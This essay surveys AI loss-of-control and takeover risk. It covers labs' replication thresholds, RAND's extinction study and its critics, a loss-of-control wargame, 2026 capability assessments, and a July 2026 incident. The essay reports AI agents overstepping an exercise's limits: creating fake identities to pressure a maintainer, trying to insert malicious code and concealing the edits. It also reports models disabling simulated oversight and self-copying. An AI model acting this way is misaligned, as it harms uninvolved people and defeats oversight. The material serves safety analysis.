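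OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split the single category of "model autonomy" into three. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, which means OpenAI measures each major new model against set thresholds for it. Replication and long-range autonomy became "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not tie to thresholds in the same way. The company said that self-improvement posed a distinct risk of a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities, whereas the threat models for the other two were not yet mature enough. The risk levels given at the start of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) are for biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and self-improvement.

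Google's thresholds changed as well. Its 2024 framework had a critical capability level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain additional copies of itself on rented hardware. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published that April, no longer has a separate heading for replication. Its headings include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and stealth and situational awareness. Google DeepMind (2025) had recommended especially strong security for models that could speed up or automate AI development, because of what their uncontrolled spread could do to society.

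METR made a similar shift, though it continued to consider replication. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR has combined its work on autonomous capabilities and on the automation of AI research into a single programme to find better ways to predict the capabilities that could lead to loss of control.

### Whether replication is dangerous by itself

The more serious objection to the original hypothesis, found in OpenAI's reasoning, is that making copies doesn't hurt anyone. The company tracks a capability only if it can identify a plausible route to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be measurable, impossible with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. For replication, OpenAI also required that the system's survival, copying and illegal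 activities together cause severe harm without help from the abilities it already tracks. If a self-copying system did its damage through expert hacking, OpenAI would count that under cybersecurity.

This avoids counting one danger twice, and it exposes a gap in the case for replication as a threat in its own right. Most of the harms that Kinniment and colleagues say a large population of copies might cause need some skill besides replication. Their examples of cheap crimes on a huge scale come closest to meeting OpenAI's condition, but they did not estimate how many copies that would take or assess whether the copies could earn enough to reach that number.

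In his commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz strongly objected to the change. He agreed that replication, long-range autonomy and self-improvement are distinct threats, but he thought it "very clearly not true" that the first two were too immature to track. Autonomy was improving quickly, and he took the RepliBench results, published the same week, as a sign that replication was close. But his evidence is about how soon systems will have the capability, while OpenAI's stated doubt was about what would happen next, which rising scores can't resolve.

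The argument about testing is a better reply to OpenAI. Companies decide that a model is safe to release partly by measuring what it can do, and those measurements lose much of their value if the model can keep improving beyond the developer's reach. On this view, replication is dangerous because it shortens the time for which every other safety assurance holds. This idea fits OpenAI's framework, under which some research categories matter because they could undermine safeguards against other risks. But the only response the framework lists for replication is to promote it to a tracked category. A worrying result on long-range autonomy, by contrast, would already require extra evidence about misalignment if the model were also highly capable in a tracked area.

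Replication is also a weak central item for a list of prerequisites because few routes to disaster need it. A person who misuses an AI model needs only one copy. A misaligned system might not have to rent computers either, because companies have good commercial reasons to run enormous numbers of copies themselves, as Karnofsky expected. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a threat of this kind from AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects the threat to apply in the near term mostly to systems at work inside AI companies. Such a system could do damage from where it already is, for instance by interfering with its successors' training.

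### A threshold chosen before the threat was understood

Anthropic and OpenAI demoted replication because their view of the threat had changed, as had Anthropic's view of how much ability would be dangerous. Models' scores on RepliBench's tasks were rising quickly at the time. It is reasonable to revise a hypothesis in this way. Anthropic had adopted its threshold as a stopgap, and keeping it after ceasing to believe in it would have meant putting effort into safeguards against the wrong thing. But when a company relaxes a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders can't easily tell whether its reasons are good unless it publishes its analysis.

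Ease of measurement also influenced the choice of the next priority, AI research. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that its evaluations would focus on AI research partly because it is easier to assess than other kinds of research, and Google notes that it can judge this capability partly from how much AI is speeding up its own work. Companies will tend to know most about threats that arise in their own work, and neither company has a comparable source of information about copies surviving on other people's computers. The new priority also has a strong independent justification, because faster AI research could bring all the other dangers forward, including replication.

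The tests covered only half of the problem. In the invented population above, growth depended on how much the copies earned and how quickly people removed them. METR and the UK AI Security Institute learned a good deal by measuring skills the copies would need. But the outcome depends at least as much on whether computing companies, banks and police could find such copies, and how fast, which RepliBench does not measure. A government could start finding out now by running exercises with those organisations, before anyone knows how capable the next model will be.

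## RAND's 2025 study of three routes to extinction

The tests for autonomous replication measured an ability without settling what harm it would do. Three researchers at RAND, an institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, started from the harm instead. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon asked what an AI would need to cause human extinction. They excluded global catastrophes that left survivors, and considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

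Vermeer described the project in an opinion article for Scientific American in May 2025. Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent, and his team doubted that such numbers were much use for making policy. An official can't learn what to protect from a risk estimate of 3 percent, but an account of how extinction could happen shows at least some of the obstacles to it.

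### A hypothesis meant to be refuted

The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change, which people commonly regard as existential risks. One convincing scenario would have refuted the hypothesis, but failing to find one would not prove it, because somebody else might think of a better scenario.

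The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis easy to defend. Suppose the team had found a scenario with a one in five chance of killing everyone if an AI attempted it. Most people would call that an extinction threat, but it would not be a conclusive one, so the hypothesis would still stand. The team's findings on each route are more informative than whether the hypothesis held up.

### The verdict on each route

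The nine countries with nuclear weapons have more than 12,000 warheads. The team concluded that even if an AI somehow launched them all, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. People live too far apart for the weapons to hit everyone, and there are too few weapons to make all the world's usable farmland radioactive. Vermeer adds that the weapons would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

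This is the most robust of the three conclusions, because the team assumed the AI could use every existing warhead and still expected survivors. The conclusion doesn't depend on how clever the AI is, and it can be checked without guessing the AI's plans. It could still be wrong if the team misjudged nuclear winter, or become outdated if countries built many more weapons.

For disease, Vermeer offers a short calculation. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would leave

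8,000,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 800,000

people alive. The world's population is a little over eight billion, so he says "more than 800,000". He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

The calculation assumes that the disease reaches everybody. If 1 percent of people stayed out of its reach, 80 million would survive however deadly it was. But counting survivors leaves out what happens to them next. If the disease killed 99.99 percent of people, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors and a town of 10,000 would have one, and they would have to find each other and grow food. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) includes a passage in which RAND's researchers wrote that the risk of extinction could be high even with enough survivors to recover, because such a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

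The team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. They thought an engineered disease could probably come close to total lethality and that AI could help it spread quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk or rule it out.

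The team did not count ordinary climate change as an extinction threat, since people could move as far as the poles if they had to. But it concluded that deliberately releasing enormous amounts of certain industrial gases, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, could leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. According to The Sociable, the team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but also found it unclear what part AI would play in bringing it about.

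The team was least sure that AI would make a difference to the route it thought most clearly able to kill everyone. This result comes close to refuting the hypothesis about AI, but does not refute it. The result is also partly about industry, since a human organisation that wanted to cause this disaster would face many of the same obstacles. Vermeer says that people do not need AI's help to destroy themselves.

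He also says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, because each would take a long and very difficult effort. The researchers acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine several methods, so the three verdicts can't simply be added up to judge the overall danger.

### Four requirements, mostly not skills

The team used the three routes to list four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. Vermeer calls them all capabilities, but only some of them are capabilities as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term.

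| Requirement | What kind of thing it is | Where people could look for it |
|---|---|---|
| An objective to cause extinction | Propensity | The system's behaviour, or the aims of whoever is using it |
| Control of key physical systems | Mostly access | The security of weapons, factories and infrastructure |
| Persuading people to help, and hiding its actions for long enough | Capability | Tests of the model, preferably with real people |
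| Carrying on without human maintainers | Partly capability, partly the state of the world | Robots, power supplies and repair work |

The first item on the list, trying to cause extinction, is not a capability. Its inclusion is a little odd, because the team had deliberately not asked whether an AI would try. They included it because each route demands so much sustained effort that they could not see extinction happening unless somebody wanted it.

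AI currently depends on infrastructure that people maintain. The Sociable reports that RAND's researchers expected this infrastructure to almost certainly shut down if most people died. The AI would then stop working while some people were still alive, and the researchers thought it would need to take further action to kill them. To keep running without human maintainers, an AI would need machines that can run power stations and replace broken parts. A language model could become much more intelligent without getting any closer to meeting this requirement.

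Vermeer says that an AI would need to meet all four requirements to cause human extinction. If he is right, the list is valuable because people could prevent extinction by reliably denying an AI any one of them. But he also thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that met all four, perhaps without intending to.

### Whether the list holds beyond the three routes

The list of four general requirements may be too long even for the routes it came from, since it seems to combine everything that came up on any route. As The Sociable reports them, the separate lists differ. The one for deliberate warming has three items: organising production on a large scale, hiding what is going on, and wanting extinction. It doesn't include carrying on without maintainers. The list for disease does, but it has no separate item for persuasion or concealment.

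An AI that lacked one of the four requirements might still cause human extinction by a route that doesn't need it, so the four may not all be necessary. The objective of causing extinction, along with some way of affecting the physical world, appears most clearly throughout the published lists.

Outside the three routes, an AI may not even need the objective of causing extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else, and Critch and Krueger describe machines changing the planet until people can't live on it. RAND found that extinction takes deliberate effort, but it studied an AI that uses weapons or pollution against a world otherwise still run by people. Its finding is weak evidence about an AI that already runs most of the economy and has no use for people.

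A person can also have the objective of causing extinction. The authors wrote that extinction would be implausible on these routes unless "an actor" was seeking it, which covers people as well as machines. People with that objective could also do some of the persuading and hiding for the AI.

The requirement for physical control applies better to other routes, since killing people involves some effect on the physical world. But an AI could get that control in several ways, including from people who willingly hand it over. It needs concealment only while somebody could still intervene, which might not be the case after a takeover. Vermeer's claim that all four capabilities are required is best read as a claim about the routes his team studied, and even then it is slightly overstated.

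### Warning signs and recommendations

The four requirements can still serve as warning signs, though some would be much easier to detect than others. Vermeer noted in 2025 that developers had already observed AI systems with some capacity for scheming and deception. An economy that could keep its data centres running without people would be easy to notice because it would need many machines. An objective to cause extinction might give no visible sign, especially in a system that was good at hiding things.

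An AI could gain physical control faster than its need for machines suggests. Another group at RAND warned policymakers that millions of robots might be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", though they expected the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. If companies buy the robots for ordinary commercial reasons, counting them will not give much warning, and anyone monitoring the risk will have to know who can change the software.

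The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) borrows a method from intelligence work, in which analysts decide in advance which observable signs would suggest that a threat is developing. It lists signs of loss of control rather than extinction, including AI systems deceiving their human operators. These signs are useful even to someone who cares only about extinction, because loss of control would probably come before extinction and watching for it would leave more time to respond.

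Vermeer's recommendations are mostly about the means of killing people. He wants fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful heat-trapping gases and better surveillance for pandemics. These measures would help whether the attacker was an AI, a government or a small group, and work on them can start before the argument about machine motives is settled. He also recommends AI safety research, even to people who do not believe in the extinction risk, because it should also reduce smaller and more certain harms.

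He opposes halting AI development. In Scientific American, he argues that shutting everything down makes sense only if people care little about AI's benefits. He says people do care, and should not give up those benefits to avoid a possible but highly uncertain catastrophe.

The study doesn't give this argument much support. Whether the benefits are worth the risk depends on how large the risk is, which the team had declined to estimate. Many people who would accept a one in 10,000 chance of extinction for the sake of better medicine would refuse a one in ten chance, though extinction would be a highly uncertain catastrophe in either case. Vermeer also treats a halt as giving up the benefits, but a temporary halt would only delay them. Delay would do harm too, including the deaths of people whom better medicine would have saved, but that harm differs from losing the benefits for good, and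 somebody would have to weigh it separately.

Some supporters of a halt ask only that governments build the legal and technical means to stop AI development, so that countries could act together if they later decided to. Vermeer's objection is much weaker against this proposal, because countries wouldn't give up any benefits until they used those means.

Other RAND researchers have continued to favour preparation over restriction. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster however AI develops, without trying to win a race to advanced AI or to slow progress towards it. The appeal of this strategy depends on whether measures short of a halt work. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*,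 wrote that the effectiveness of legal and policy measures remains uncertain, so they consulted 24 experts.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory, one of the two organisations behind TakeOverBench, published a reply the month after the study came out, accusing the team of answering the wrong question. It argued that people who seize power usually do so by showing enough strength to make further resistance look pointless, and seldom by killing everyone they want to rule. An AI that won control this way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

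The Observatory's example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. It gave the death toll as 1,150 and the population of the Netherlands as nine million, and the country surrendered:

1,150 / 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013 percent

The Observatory pointed out that an attacker might need to kill only about 0.01 percent of a population to get its way. That share of the world's eight billion people would be about 800,000. Extinction would take far more deaths, since Vermeer pointed out that a disaster could kill 99.99 percent of people and still not be an extinction.

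But the ratio greatly understates what the conquest took. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion, with German troops already fighting inside the country, and the Dutch believed that more cities would be next. Germany needed a large army as well as those 1,150 deaths to force the surrender, and an AI would need some equivalent of that army. The Dutch government then carried on from London, and the Allies drove the Germans out five years later. An AI that controlled the whole world would have no Allies to fear, which helps the Observatory's case, but it would also have had to subdue every country that might have fought back as the Allies did.

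The Observatory thought an AI could also win people over, and quoted the historian Yuval Noah Harari on how people have fought wars for the sake of illusions. Its other main complaint was that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and warming. This criticism is fair, because a study of three known dangers can't cover those that haven't been invented yet. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) thinks it likely that new technology will make even more devastating weapons possible.

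The Observatory did agree with the decision to study what AI could do rather than its motives, and it thought the full report was more nuanced than the *Scientific American* article. For example, the team considered some ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons to be serious risks, even though they did not expect extinction to follow. The Observatory was less fair in calling the team's approach "wait and see", because Vermeer recommends arms reductions, pandemic surveillance and safety research.

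Some readers of the reply defended RAND. One argued that the Observatory had unfairly changed the standard, because RAND had chosen to study ways of killing everyone and had never offered reassurance about lesser disasters. This reader added that losing control to an AI would not make nuclear weapons more capable of wiping out humanity. The Observatory answered that an AI in control of a population could do what it liked with those people, and would be in no hurry. Another reader thought that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should begin by naming a scenario RAND had missed.

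### Testing both claims

Both sides can be right, because they are describing different parts of the same total. Leaving aside people who use AI to kill, and counting an extinction as "direct" if it happens without an earlier takeover, the chance of extinction is

P(extinction) = P(direct extinction) + P(takeover) × P(extinction, given takeover)

RAND studied the direct part of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that direct extinction has a probability of 0.1 percent, that a takeover has a probability of 5 percent, and that one takeover in five leads to extinction. The total risk of extinction is then 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 percent. If RAND's obstacles made direct extinction impossible, the total would fall only to 1 percent. For someone who thought takeover had a probability of 0.1 percent, the total would be 0.12 percent, and most of it would be the direct risk that RAND's obstacles affect.

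The reader who defended RAND's scope was right about what the study set out to do. But Vermeer's headline question was whether AI could really kill off humans. People who read that this would be very hard will reasonably take that as an answer about the whole risk, which it is only if a takeover is also very hard or rarely ends in extinction.

The Observatory showed that a takeover would remove most of the obstacles RAND had identified. It did not show that an AI could achieve a takeover, and it admitted that calculations could do little to prove or disprove such a scenario. It also passed over the fact that an AI with complete control would still have to want people dead, or be indifferent enough to let them die. Its argument therefore depends more on motives than RAND's does, even though it praised RAND for leaving them out. It said that an AI capable of takeover would be dangerous either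 because its own aims were bad or because a malicious person was using it, which is true but doesn't establish how often the result would be extinction.

RAND's list would be much less useful if someone described a route to extinction that clearly didn't need one of the four requirements, and the takeover route already looks like one. The Observatory's argument consists of a historical analogy and a sound point about logic. It would be stronger if it also explained what an AI would use in place of the invading army, and how governments with their own AI systems would respond.

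The Existential Risk Observatory's joint project on threat models has begun with a review of those already published. *Solving the Right Problem*, written with MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, describes a field with no consolidated overview of these models, so researchers and policymakers may be using different ones without noticing. The paper's dispute with RAND is a good example.

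### Rehearsing a loss of control

RAND researchers also asked what officials would do if AI systems got out of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, describes a two-hour exercise that was run four times, beginning in the spring of 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, played the senior members of the US National Security Council, who had to recommend a response to the president.

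The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were reported around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

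In the first half, the players found that nearly all of their response depended on who was responsible. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they might want China in an international coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close help at the same time, so a wrong guess could have ruined the chance to respond correctly.

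This kind of problem doesn't appear on any list of what an AI would need. RAND's four requirements include hiding from people, but in the exercise the AI's actions were obvious and only their source was hidden. Not knowing the source was enough to stall some of the most useful responses. The players wanted a way to trace AI-driven attacks quickly. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as better defending critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

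They asked for many things the government did not have. In all four runs they wanted to shut down selected machines but not everything, and doubted that the government could do it. They would have needed to know which systems were in use and to have arrangements with their makers, some of them foreign. They also wanted backups for services such as finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China set up before any crisis. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they planned to use to coordinate these measures.

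Some requests conflicted. In every run, at least some players argued that defending against AI attacks would require AI defences, and wanted plans to keep developing them during the emergency. That would be difficult for a government that was also trying to shut systems down. Players in two runs disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

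The four runs produced a list of weaknesses that experienced officials noticed within two hours, many of which would also matter in an ordinary cyberattack. The runs are not evidence that the AI attack in the scenario is likely or even possible, because Smith and colleagues assumed its success, which the Observatory had left unexplained. They also did not test whether the capabilities the players requested would have helped, but they plan to give players some of them in later runs and see what changes.

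RAND's other project looked at how people would know that such an emergency had begun. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control, how safeguards would affect them or what the best warning signs are. It also found that AI companies had no consistent approach to raising the alarm and no clear thresholds existed for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

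Even the definition of loss of control was unsettled. Somani and colleagues define it as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An AI that escaped its restrictions for a weekend and could have caused a catastrophe might count under the first definition but not the second. The broader definition is more useful for emergency planning because officials need to act while they can still regain control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, distinguish degrees of loss of control, which would let a government match its response to an incident's severity.

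Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of an incident and criteria for detecting one. They want companies to write down who raises the alarm and when, and to practise the procedure regularly. They also suggest that governments consider requiring reports of AI risks and incidents, and protect employees who speak up. At the time, detection relied mostly on developers testing and monitoring their own models, with little independent checking.

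Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work once an AI has gained significant control over resources, which makes speed important. In RAND's exercise, it took a week to confirm that AI agents were behind the first attack, and by then the players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible.

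## What expert panels and tests of 2026 say about actual systems

In 2026, two expert panels compared lists of dangerous capabilities with the AI systems of the time, and both concluded that those systems could not yet cause a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including people nominated by over 30 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* followed in July, two months after a conference with participants from 13 countries. Later tests and a serious incident that July have made parts of their conclusion harder to defend.

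### What the panels concluded

The February panel selected seven capabilities that could help an AI system escape human control, and said the selection was incomplete.

| Capability | Finding in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities (planning, acting and using tools alone) | Agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to obstacles |
| Deception | Researchers had produced fairly simple examples in laboratories |
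| Theory of mind (working out what people believe and want) | No separate finding |
| Situational awareness | Models regularly recognised test prompts as tests |
| Oversight evasion | Some models disabled simulated oversight after researchers told them to reach a goal "at all costs" |
| Persuasion | In experiments, AI-written content could be as effective as human-written content |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing identity checks to rent computers |

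A loss of control would require a system to combine several of these capabilities over a long time in the real world, which the panel judged to be beyond current systems. Models that had shown such behaviour in experiments had usually failed in basic ways or been noticed. In one study, researchers presented a model with code and weights described as its own, and it copied them to new servers, but the panel saw a large gap between that and surviving real attempts at removal.

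The panel also reported a lack of detailed threat modelling and said it was difficult to assess how capable a model would have to be to justify mandatory safeguards. Even if people agreed on thresholds, capabilities might interact in ways that made it hard to tell when a model had crossed one.

These gaps also weaken the reassuring part of the verdict, that systems fall short of a dangerous level. Judging that requires at least a rough idea of where the level is. A rough idea was enough in February because agents were still failing at basic things, but the judgement gets harder as their failures become less basic.

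The Singapore Consensus of July says that evidence of control-undermining capabilities is growing but that they remain insufficient. This is weaker than independent confirmation of the February report, because the Consensus cites that report for the claim, and Bengio, who chaired the report, also sat on the steering committee in Singapore. The Consensus is a research agenda, and it describes assessing loss of control as much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science.

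The paper nonetheless expresses more concern than its verdict suggests. It cites existing projects in which AI agents earned money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. It also reports credible fears among scientists that some AI systems could soon become an "invasive species in cyberspace".

### Long autonomous work

The February panel's doubts about long tasks have become outdated faster than its other judgments. The main evidence is METR's time-horizon tests, which by early 2026 were running short of tasks that the best models failed. Most of the original tasks had taken human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval is wide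 enough that the model might usually fail at tasks that take a person a full working day, or might complete half of those that take eight working days.

METR then added much longer tasks. Using these, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, while the February panel had used METR's older figure of seven months. Over the nine months between the two publications, the difference is large:

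doubling every 7 months: 2^(9/7) ≈ 2.4 times as long

doubling every 3.6 months: 2^(9/3.6) ≈ 5.7 times as long

At the faster pace, the best horizon would reach 40 hours about two months after METR's November report. A 40-hour horizon is a full score on TakeOverBench.

That report also gives a reason not to rely too much on any single figure. In January Cotra predicted that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought this was far too low. The November figure was close to her January forecast, but METR had changed the tasks, so the two can't be compared directly.

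Models did much worse when success was a matter of judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

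These failures matter for takeover scenarios because no program can check whether a plan against human opponents is good. An AI trying to gain power would have to decide whom to trust, what its opponents know and when to give up on a plan. It might get clear feedback only after a mistake had exposed it. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks is good evidence of how well an AI could carry out the technical parts of such a plan, but much weaker evidence of whether it could choose a good one.

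### AI research

AI systems now do a substantial share of the work of building AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and leading a quarter of the work does not necessarily make the work overall a quarter faster.

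METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the speed of progress directly, with unusually deep access to the company. Its main result, as reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

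The effect of AI alone would be smaller than this doubling. If AI caused 60 percent of the increase, for example, progress without it would have run at 1.4 times the earlier rate, so AI multiplied the pace by 2/1.4, or about 1.4. METR's earlier warning sign was much higher: AI that made researchers ten times as productive, although productivity and overall progress are different measures.

Mowshowitz is much more alarmed. He stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and he thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive their own development, less than a year away. Outsiders can't check much of the case for or against this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could say when a conclusion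 depended on redacted material, and it added that much of this material could be interpreted in several ways.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a smaller experiment that avoids the secrecy, randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same piece of AI training software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times (8/4.4). The experiment compared two AI models, so the benefit over working without AI could be larger. It was also a pilot with only one task, and the software's speed is very easy to measure.

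The same limit affects broader measurements. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train models on the results. Epoch AI warned that progress in other abilities might not have sped up as much. A self-improving AI would need to be good at choosing research directions, which is one of the hardest abilities to check. The poor evaluations that models designed for METR are a small piece of evidence that models are not yet good at this.

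### Cyber operations, persuasion and physical systems

The Singapore Consensus reports that new models abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. Some developers say their tests can no longer rule out a "high" level of cyber risk. Anthropic also described a largely automated series of attacks in 2025 by people misusing its model, so the capability was already causing trouble regardless of the model's own motives.

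The elevenfold figure is a count of discovered flaws, which defenders can use to fix their software, so it can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more. It also doesn't measure whether an AI has Bostrom's hacking superpower, which would require beating the rest of the world's civilisation, including defenders with similar models. An AI would need much less capability to seriously damage one badly defended organisation.

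For persuasion, the February report's finding that AI-written content can match human-written content in experiments is more relevant than a score on a word game against another AI. But reading a persuasive text is brief, while the AI in RAND's scenarios would have to win people's help and keep it while hiding what the help was for. A test of individual conversations could exaggerate the danger, but it could also understate it, because a model only as persuasive as an ordinary person could still have a large effect by talking to millions of people at once.

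Neither panel lists control of physical systems as a capability in its assessment of loss of control. The February report treats such control mostly as a matter of deployment, which includes the importance of the systems an AI interacts with, the channels through which it can affect them and its permissions.

Those questions cover an AI that causes a blackout, but they leave out RAND's requirement that the AI keep operating after its human maintainers are gone. The February panel noted that leading models still had trouble reasoning about physical space. The Singapore Consensus recommends using simulations to get early warning of whether general-purpose vision models could help many people misuse drones. Neither assessment describes a test of whether AI systems and robots could together run a data centre, its power supply and its source of spare parts without people.

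### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems, where AI agents were doing a cybersecurity exercise. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models had attempted the exercise in 122 runs on simulated networks. In 10 runs, an agent had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

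| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The institute stopped all runs within an hour of the alert, and its investigation found no evidence of real-world harm.

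This is much more worrying evidence of capability than a lie told in a game, because the agent kept going for a long time, responded to setbacks and deceived people who had not agreed to take part. The runs also bear on whether AI systems would cooperate with one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and other material it had left behind. Because of this reuse, the runs were not fully independent, and the 21 percent in the table is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do such things elsewhere.

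The conditions were also unusual. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution, but agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. None of them tried to break out of the secure environment or attack the institute's own systems.

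Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, found in the company's own records, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The rate of four cases in 481 million is tiny partly because most of those transcripts probably gave a model no opportunity to do anything similar. A first scan flagged only 9.2 million of them for closer review. Anthropic had missed one of the four cases in an earlier, narrower search.

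UK AISI believes its agents were trying to complete the task they had been set. This makes the incident evidence of a propensity to use harmful means, but not of a wish for power or for anyone's death. Instrumental convergence predicts this sort of behaviour, since false identities and other people's help were useful for reaching the goal. Thorstad had objected that no known case of misalignment comes close to what Carlsmith's argument needs. The incident is a better example than an agent that collects too many keys, but it is still very far from showing a willingness to disempower humanity.

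### Did the model think it was all a game?

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. If it had simply misunderstood its situation, clearer information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They added facts to a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. Then they let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

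After about four additions, Mythos 5's responses more often than not included a statement that going ahead was out of bounds and would do harm, but it still went ahead in every run the researchers observed, even with 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition usually worked, but a 12 percent failure rate would be alarming in a system with access to anything important.

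Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between words and actions in six of the seven models they compared, including two from OpenAI. But when they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

They also examined the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 often inferred from the presence of a file for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid justification the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Unbiased mistakes would probably have gone in both directions, so the pattern supports their suggestion that the model was reasoning towards the answer that let it continue.

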